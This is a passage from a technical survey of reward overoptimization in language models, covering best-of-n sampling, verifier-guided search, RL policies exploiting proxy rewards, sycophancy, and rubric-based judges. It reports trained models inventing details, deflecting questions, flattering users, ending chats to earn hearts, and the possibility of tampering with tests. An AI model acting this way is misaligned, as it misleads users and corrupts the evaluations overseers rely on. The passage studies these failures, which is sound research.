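If the classifier only passes or fails outputs, quality levels off but never falls. Quality can fall if the classifier gives graded scores and the developer keeps the highest-scoring output. For the last column, suppose that one in a hundred of the bad outputs that pass scores above every good output, and that scores are otherwise uninformative among passing outputs. Only about one output in 10,000 is bad but scores this high, but with 10,000 samples the developer draws at least one 63% of the time.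 Classifiers that guard deployed systems also make errors, and persistent search tends to find them.

### An early verifier for mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues saw a rise and fall of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a year before Gao and colleagues published their curves. They tested their verifiers on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The verifiers were outcome reward models, and the system returned the solution that the verifier ranked highest (*V-STaR*, 2024).

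With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved as the number of solutions sampled per problem rose to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the search had begun to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They generally used 100 solutions, which captured most of the benefit with modest computation.

### When best-of-n must lose true reward

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study which proxies produce such a fall. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, and let R(u) be the average true reward at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner of best-of-n has density n uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of its KL divergence, so its average true reward is

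T(n) = ∫ R(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du = R(1) − ∫ R′(u) uⁿ du

The second form follows from integration by parts, where R′ is the slope of R. As n grows, uⁿ shrinks toward zero everywhere except near u = 1, so eventually only the slope among the top-scoring outputs matters. If R slopes downward there, T(n) ends up above R(1) and falls toward it. So best-of-n eventually loses true reward whenever true reward declines as the proxy score approaches its maximum, even if the proxy is right everywhere else.

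For example, let R(u) = u − u⁴⁰⁰. True reward rises with the proxy over the bottom 98.5% of outputs, then drops to zero over the top 1.5%. The formula gives T(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 400), which is 0.50 for one sample, peaks at 0.90 for 20, and falls to 0.79 for 100 and 0.28 for 1,000.

Whether true reward rises at first depends on the whole range of proxy scores. Best-of-2 yields higher true reward on average than a single draw exactly when true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated across ordinary outputs. A proxy can easily meet this condition and still fail among the outputs it scores highest.

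Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that T(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too general. If true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere, T(n) rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and approaches 1 by n = 10,000. The published proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if R itself has at most one turning point, which is plausible for many proxies but not guaranteed.

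### Choosing how many samples to draw

The paper's method for choosing n, HedgeTune, needs a one-time sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. In practice, the true scores might come from a judge model that is too expensive to run on every output. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of T(n) is zero:

∫ R(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

It then rounds n to a whole number. T(n) may have more than one turning point, so calculating it for every n of interest would be safer, and the same sample allows this. The sample also has to be large enough to include outputs like the winners. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the winner typically comes from the top 0.1% or so, and a calibration set of 10,000 outputs has only about ten in that range.

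HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples, and the developer sets the average number drawn. For the same average proxy percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible.

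Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, after reversing the top of the proxy's ranking. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with around 50 or more samples. They then trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some of these proxies, gold reward rose and then fell, and tuning n or λ avoided the fall. Where a proxy consistently disagreed with the gold model, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

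### When best-of-n is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-n can come to the best policy that an imperfect reward model allows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, and let R_max be the largest possible reward. Pick any better policy as a target, and let C be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any output. Leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of the target's true reward by at most

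R_max exp(−n/C) + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain outputs as good as the target's. The second term grows because best-of-n can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to n. The mean squared error on selected outputs can therefore reach nε², and the average error can reach ε√n.

Under this bound, the recommended number of samples n is about C log(R_max/ε). Suppose reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and ε is 0.01. A target policy that gives only correct answers makes each of them 10 times as likely, so C is 10 and n is about 46. The second term is then 0.07. At 10,000 samples it is 1, which is the entire range of the reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

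This example is a favorable case for best-of-n, because the target raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a result better by more than a logarithmic factor in such cases. If the target favors some outputs far more than others, even the best choice of n can leave a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01. The researchers expect this to matter more when the true reward covers the quality of a proof as well as the final answer. In either case, the right n depends on the prompt and on quantities that developers don't know.

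An alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty without training. It draws n outputs, uses their scores to set a cutoff, and accepts outputs with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed the cutoff. The penalty weight controls how strongly the method favors high scores, so a larger n brings the samples closer to that policy without adding much optimization pressure. True reward provably stays above a fixed level however large n becomes.

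They tested both methods on GSM8K, drawing up to 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
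| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, heavy sampling reduced accuracy below its starting level. With the two strongest, best-of-8,192 still gave large gains, and pessimism did not improve on it. The comparison slightly favors pessimism over best-of-n, because the researchers chose the best penalty weight for pessimism but did not tune n.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

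Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the chi-squared approach is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, including good ones. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network on the policy's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so they subtract its weighted error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires no correctness labels.

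They generated up to 512 answers per problem with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with OASST, a general preference model rather than a dedicated verifier. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. They trained the network only on GSM8K answers but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

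| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score (last column) worked nearly as well there as combining the two. It worked better on the other test sets, where adding the reward model's score made the selection worse. Much of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers.

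The choice of features also affected accuracy. In a separate GSM8K test with 512 samples, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with a random network's, using the same penalty weight for both. The penalty takes about as much compute to calculate as scoring an answer with the reward model.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-n scores only finished solutions. In step-level beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and a verifier scores all the results. The search keeps the top few, extends them, and repeats until the solutions are complete. This avoids extending hopeless attempts, but the search cannot recover a good partial solution after discarding it. If each step has a 5% chance of eliminating every partial solution that could still succeed, only about 36% of 20-step searches keep one to the end.

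*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes this risk by adding normally distributed noise to the verifier's scores. Suppose only one candidate can still lead to the right answer, and its average score is two standard deviations of the noise above the others'. It gets the top score 82% of the time against three bad candidates, but only 38% of the time against 63. A larger set may also include more good candidates, so the net effect depends on how often the policy produces them. Keeping several top-scoring candidates helps, because the search then fails only if all of them are bad.

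*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares verifier-guided beam search with independent sampling on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The outcome verifier estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the process verifier estimates whether each step is correct.

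| Problem difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than independent sampling when it returned one solution and worse when it returned 32, with larger losses on harder problems. Yu, Li and Wang traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome verifier to a step where the verifier ranked every usable partial solution too low to be kept. However, coverage counts any correct solution from independent sampling as a success, as if a perfect checker would later find it. The losses in the table therefore don't show that search would return worse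 final answers when an imperfect verifier also makes the final choice.

Joo and Klabjan measured final-answer accuracy and found a much smaller difference. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, increasing the budget from 16 to 64 solutions raised best-of-n accuracy from 75.2% to 76.8% and beam search accuracy from 72.4% to 76.6%. Beam search, which scores every step, had no advantage over best-of-n, which scores finished solutions.

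They then changed the rule for keeping partial solutions to penalize groups of similar ones, because a verifier that overrates one probably overrates the others. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.8% and 78.8%. Across both models and budgets on GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points relative to ordinary beam search. The paper's headline figure of 17–35% is an average relative improvement that includes two 30-problem competition exams, on which beam search often solved fewer than five problems.

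Beam search can fail even when the verifier makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search misses the best output even with an exact value function. This can happen because a value function averages over the possible continuations of a partial solution. For example, an opening that leads to a perfect answer 10% of the time and to a worthless one otherwise has a value of 0.1. A search for the single best answer would discard it in favor of an opening that always leads to a mediocre answer worth 0.5.

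### How judges treat selected images

Selection also affects the classifiers researchers use to evaluate results. In Bhatnagar's text-to-image study, people labeled 796 images, half best-of-16 picks from the base model and half single images from the trained model. Their labels made it possible to measure the two automatic judges' errors.

| Judge | Source of images | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted |
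|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Best-of-16 | 78.9% | 13.6% |
| Object detector | Trained model | 89.7% | 9.4% |
| Vision-language model | Best-of-16 | 95.0% | 34.7% |
| Vision-language model | Trained model | 95.0% | 18.8% |

The detector judge rejected about a fifth of the correct best-of-16 images but a tenth of the correct images from the trained model. The judge resembles the reward used in training, and both check colors with the same classifier. The difference in rejection rates was largest for prompts that specified colors, but replacing the classifier did not remove it, so the shared classifier explains only part of the difference.

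The vision-language judge erred in favor of best-of-16. Another vision-language model had picked each of these images from a set of 16, so the wrong ones tended to contain mistakes that such models overlook. People's judgments put the trained model ahead by 5.5 percentage points and the detector judge put it ahead by 10.8, but the vision-language judge put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5. Two other vision-language judges, one of them four times as large, also accepted the wrong best-of-16 images.

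## What policies learn to exploit during long training

Training can make a rare behavior common, so it can exploit faults in a reward model that best-of-n sampling would seldom reach. The most detailed study of this kind of exploitation is *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in which Wang and colleagues trained small policies for 600 steps and then identified which features of the answers had raised proxy reward without raising gold reward.

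### How training and selection find faults

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of overrated answer once in 10,000 times, best-of-256 returns that kind of answer for at most about 2.5% of prompts, however highly the reward model scores it. The odds stay the same for every later prompt.

Long training can make a rare behavior common if it scores highly. The policies in the study wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, or about 307,000 answers in a full run. A behavior that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers would appear about 30 times in a run even if its probability never changed. But each time the behavior scores highly, training makes it more likely, often on other prompts too, so it appears and is reinforced more often. If its frequency doubled 13 times, it would rise from one answer in 10,000 to about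 80% of answers.

During training, a policy mostly learns to exploit reward model errors that it can use in the same way on many prompts, such as inflated scores for a certain layout. An error that helps on only one prompt adds little to its overall reward. Best-of-n sampling instead picks whichever response the reward model overrates on the current prompt, whether or not the same error occurs on others.

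### The testbed and its index

Wang and colleagues used three families of open models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Policies from all three families responded to 20,000 prompts. The researchers labeled 111,515 pairs of these responses using the average score of the two gold models, and trained every proxy on data from this pool. For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama proxies, with three runs for each of the four combinations. The two proxies had equal held-out accuracy, so overall accuracy cannot explain why policies learned different habits from them.

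Every ten steps, the policy answered the same 500 evaluation prompts, and both the proxy and the gold models scored the answers. The researchers measured unbacked gain with an index:

index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

Both gains are measured from the untrained policy, in standard deviations of the scores on the starting policies' outputs. If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in gold reward. An index of 1 means gold reward has not changed, and a higher index means it has fallen below its starting level. The researchers calculated the index only once proxy reward had risen by at least 0.25, because the ratio is unstable for smaller gains.

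If the proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold score would stay the same however strong the optimization. The correlation between proxy and gold scores was about 0.71 before reinforcement learning, so the index would stay near 0.29. Best-of-n roughly fits this pattern, with an index between 0.24 and 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4 nats.

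Reinforcement learning doesn't fit it. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. By the end of training, the average index for each of the four combinations of policy and proxy was between 0.41 and 0.66. At 4 nats, however, reinforcement learning had a lower index than best-of-n in three of the four combinations, although it usually gains less reward per nat. The policies then continued to more than 100 nats, far beyond the range of best-of-n.

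### Stalling and falling

The index rose because gold reward leveled off while proxy reward kept growing. Gold reward did not collapse, but this can't be determined from the index alone. Suppose two policies each end with a proxy gain of 2 and a gold gain of 1.2, so both have an index of 0.4. The first policy's gold gain climbed to 1.2 and stayed there, while the second's reached 1.8 and then fell. Stopping earlier would have saved computation in both cases, but it would have produced a better model only in the second. Wang and colleagues therefore report the drop from the peak separately, and it was small.

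A stall also suggests a different kind of fault from a fall. In a stall, whatever earns the extra proxy reward makes no difference to gold reward on average, whereas in a fall it makes the answers worse. *R-Align* (2026) describes a fall. Two judge models that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three reward-model benchmarks each supplied the reward for training the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Reward rose steadily under both judges, but under one of them the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

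### Formatting and length

To find out what raised proxy reward without raising gold reward, Wang and colleagues first looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward. A judge model described the differences in 228 such pairs. The answers with higher proxy reward more often had structured formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. None of these answers contained text addressed to the grader.

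The researchers then wrote eight rules that each remove one feature and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If removing an answer's formatting lowers its proxy reward more than its gold reward, some of the proxy reward for the formatting was unbacked. The table shows the share of unbacked gain associated with formatting and with length at step 600. Answers averaged about 220 tokens at the start of training.

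| Policy | Proxy | Index | Formatting's share | Length's share | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 22% | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | At most 4% | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 8% | 14% | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | At most 4% | 22% | 553 |

The policies learned to exploit formatting during training. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for −20% of the unbacked reward at step 100, meaning it added more gold reward than proxy reward. By step 600, its share had risen to 35%. Formatting probably improved the answers at first, but training continued past the point where it helped. Best-of-n sampling, which could only choose among the starting policy's answers, gained no unbacked reward from formatting.

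Together, the eight rules explained 6% to 30% of the unbacked gain. The combined figure can be lower than the figure for formatting alone because some features offset the effect of formatting. For example, closing summaries usually raised gold reward more than proxy reward.

The rules hardly changed the length of answers, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by comparing the three runs of each combination, which answered the same prompts at different lengths. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. Longer answers had slightly higher gold reward for Qwen policies and lower gold reward for Llama policies. The researchers suggest that the Qwen policies were elaborating and the Llama policies were padding. Length and the eight rules together account for at most about half of the unbacked gain.

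### Invented details and deflected questions

Some of the remaining gain came from the content of the answers. The researchers asked each policy about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify the item. They also asked 300 factual questions with known answers.

| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
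|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against two equally accurate proxies ended up with opposite habits. Those trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and invented details in 97% to 100% of the tests. The starting policies already invented details in 83% and 95%, so training strengthened an existing habit. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. This habit was mostly new, since the starting policies left only 10% and 21% unanswered.

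The scores explain much of the difference. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than admissions of uncertainty, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower. The Llama proxy did not score the Qwen policy's invented details higher, and after training it scored them well below honest answers.

The Llama policy fits this pattern less well. Its proxy initially scored the policy's inventions 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet training against the proxy cut the rate of invention from 95% to 30%. The policy may have learned to deflect ordinary questions, where deflecting earned more reward, and generalized this to questions about things that do not exist.

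The same policy's accuracy on factual questions fell from 35% to 2% while its average gold reward stayed nearly flat. A plateau in average reward is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gotten worse.

### Why sycophancy persisted without growing

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding a hint to each factual question, saying the user thought a certain wrong answer was correct but wasn't sure. They counted only responses that chose either the correct answer or the suggested wrong one. Before training, the hint raised the share choosing the suggested wrong answer by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama. Training changed each increase by at most nine points.

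The proxies scored responses that followed the hint about the same as other responses, while the gold models scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The proxies therefore overrated sycophantic responses, but they put little pressure on a policy to become more sycophantic, because training depends only on differences in proxy reward between possible responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. For one prompt, let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and C the same average over all the others. The formula weights every answer by exp(r/β), so the share of agreeing answers becomes

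pA / (pA + (1 − p)C)

Suppose a policy is trained to maximize a learned reward r, minus a penalty of weight β on its KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user, A the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and C the average over its other answers. If A equals C, the share of agreeing answers stays at p, whatever the value of β. If p is 40%, β is 0.5 and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every other answer, A is e (about 2.7) times C and the share rises to 64%. Because exponentials give the highest scores the most weight, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise A above C when β is small. Sycophancy can therefore grow under strong optimization even if agreeing answers score lower on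 average.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic as n increased, and on the rest it made them less so. The stable rate in the testbed therefore resulted from how those two proxies scored agreement. Sycophancy should grow under a reward model that favors agreement.

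### More preference data

Training the proxies on more comparisons reduced unbacked gain considerably. Wang and colleagues measured this with best-of-64 sampling, averaging the index over all nine combinations of policy family and proxy family:

| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Average index | Range across policy families |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
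| 80,000 | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

The first fourfold increase in data lowered the index by 0.17 and the second by 0.08. The amount of data mattered much more than whether the policy and proxy came from the same family. Proxies scored their own family's outputs about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimization did not increase this bias.

These figures describe selection at about 3 nats of KL divergence, and it is unknown whether the fall would be as large after long training. The proxies in the reinforcement learning runs had learned from only 3,000 or 20,000 comparisons, but more data of the same kind might not remove the reward for invented details, because the prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions.

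### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Similar problems reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

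OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

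OpenAI is more tentative about why the model changed. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. The company believes these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift. A shorter OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment comparing versions of the model trained with and without the ratings.

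The posts also contain no reward curves, so it is unclear whether quality rose and then fell during training or whether the new mix of rewards favored agreeable answers from the beginning. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert goes further than OpenAI and says the ratings overpowered the primary rewards. He also suggests, explicitly as an intuition, that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a learned model predicted the ratings or how much weight they had.

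Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a controlled comparison from Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on the classifier's score and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

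| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the classifier's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react that way at the end of a conversation. The optimized models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

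The classifier's predictions held up, since users did leave more hearts. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of a good answer. However, the helpfulness score also comes from a reward model. Han and colleagues note that emphasizing one objective leaves less room to optimize the others, so some of the decline in helpfulness may reflect improvement the model never made rather than damage caused by pursuing hearts.

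### Whether the small-model findings carry over

Wang and colleagues looked for the same habits in three public series of models with seven or eight billion parameters. In each series, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common after preference training. It did not increase further in the final stage, which used checkable rewards and no reward model. These results show that preference training encourages formatting in larger models too, but they don't show how much of that formatting is unbacked.

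A larger policy doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions against the same weak judge. A panel of stronger judges rated the larger policies' answers higher. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies earned higher gold ratings when the judge gave only a verdict, but their largest policy declined early under a Thinking judge.

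A larger reward model can make a policy less likely to exploit answer length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when the reward model had seven billion parameters, but answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter judge and still adjusted the reward to favor shorter answers. That could be partly to save computation, so it does not prove that the larger judge overrated length.

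The clearest deployed example from 2026 is the GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher. This is more direct evidence of a cause than the company published about GPT-4o, though the post does not explain how OpenAI computed the reward.

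The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, even though the reward applied only with those instructions. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the personality. Reusing a model's outputs as training data can therefore pass on an exploit even after developers have removed the reward that encouraged it.

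Deflection also occurred in a deployed model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes training Cursor's coding model on user responses. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Edits became much rarer until the developers changed the reward. Part of that reward came from rules about edits, and the team kept revising the system, so this is a looser comparison than the others.

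These cases support the general finding that policies adopt whatever habits the reward favors, but they don't show that 41% to 66% of the gain would be unbacked in a large system, or that its gold reward would level off. Larger models may also exploit different faults. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in their survey that as policies become more capable, they move from exploiting surface features to fabricating reasoning, and then to manipulating the evaluator and tampering with the tools or tests that measure success. So although the small policies' answers contained no text aimed at the grader, stronger policies might still produce it.

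## Written criteria and constitutions as rewards

People can inspect and revise a rubric or constitution more easily than a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons, but the policy still learns from a judge model's scores. A high score can mislead because the judge misapplied the text or because the text left out something that matters, and a more accurate judge corrects only the first problem.

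### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, such as preferring the answer that a wise and polite person would give. For each comparison, a language model read a conversation, two answers and one principle drawn at random, then chose the answer that fitted the principle better.

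The researchers used the labeling model's probabilities as labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% probability for answer B corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. They fitted a preference model to about 183,000 model-labeled comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the policy against it. The preference model scored answers without seeing the principles, so it could add its own errors to those of the labeling model.

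Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or told them in most replies that they were valued and cared for. They recognized this as overoptimization and reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They also found that using 16 principles instead of one made the preference model more robust, and that labels preserving the labeling model's uncertainty worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

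When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers restricted them to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label implies a score gap of only 0.41, while a 99% label implies 4.6, so the restriction reduced the reward the policy could gain from extreme answers. The evidence for these improvements was mostly qualitative.

### From a rubric to a reward

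Many newer systems skip the preference model. Each prompt has its own rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of those yes-or-no verdicts. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights:

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Negative weights count by their size, so R always lies between 0 and 1.

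Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to leaning forward, 3 to pinching the nose, 2 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to making a false claim, which is scored as 2 points for avoiding one. A short, accurate answer that doesn't mention doctors scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83. A longer answer that covers all three points but makes a false claim also scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12.

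The longer answer scores 1 if the judge misses the false claim. Even a perfect judge would give it a 1 if the rubric had no criterion against false claims. The policy learns the same bad behavior in both cases, but developers need to improve the judge in the first and the rubric in the second.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission in which the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia receives full marks. Vague criteria are harder to classify. In another example from the paper, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without stating the correct one, and a wrong definition passes. A more precise criterion would help, but so might a judge that knows more mathematics.

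### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge errors and omissions separately. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All four runs had a small KL penalty. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

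Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
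| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel said the policy had not met about two thirds of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited it with meeting. On the untrained policy's answers, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria.

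The share may have risen because real improvements ran out while the judge kept making errors as often as before, rather than because the policy was exploiting the judge at a faster rate. The panel's scores fit the first explanation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the average panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

The medical policies were also evaluated on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

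The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

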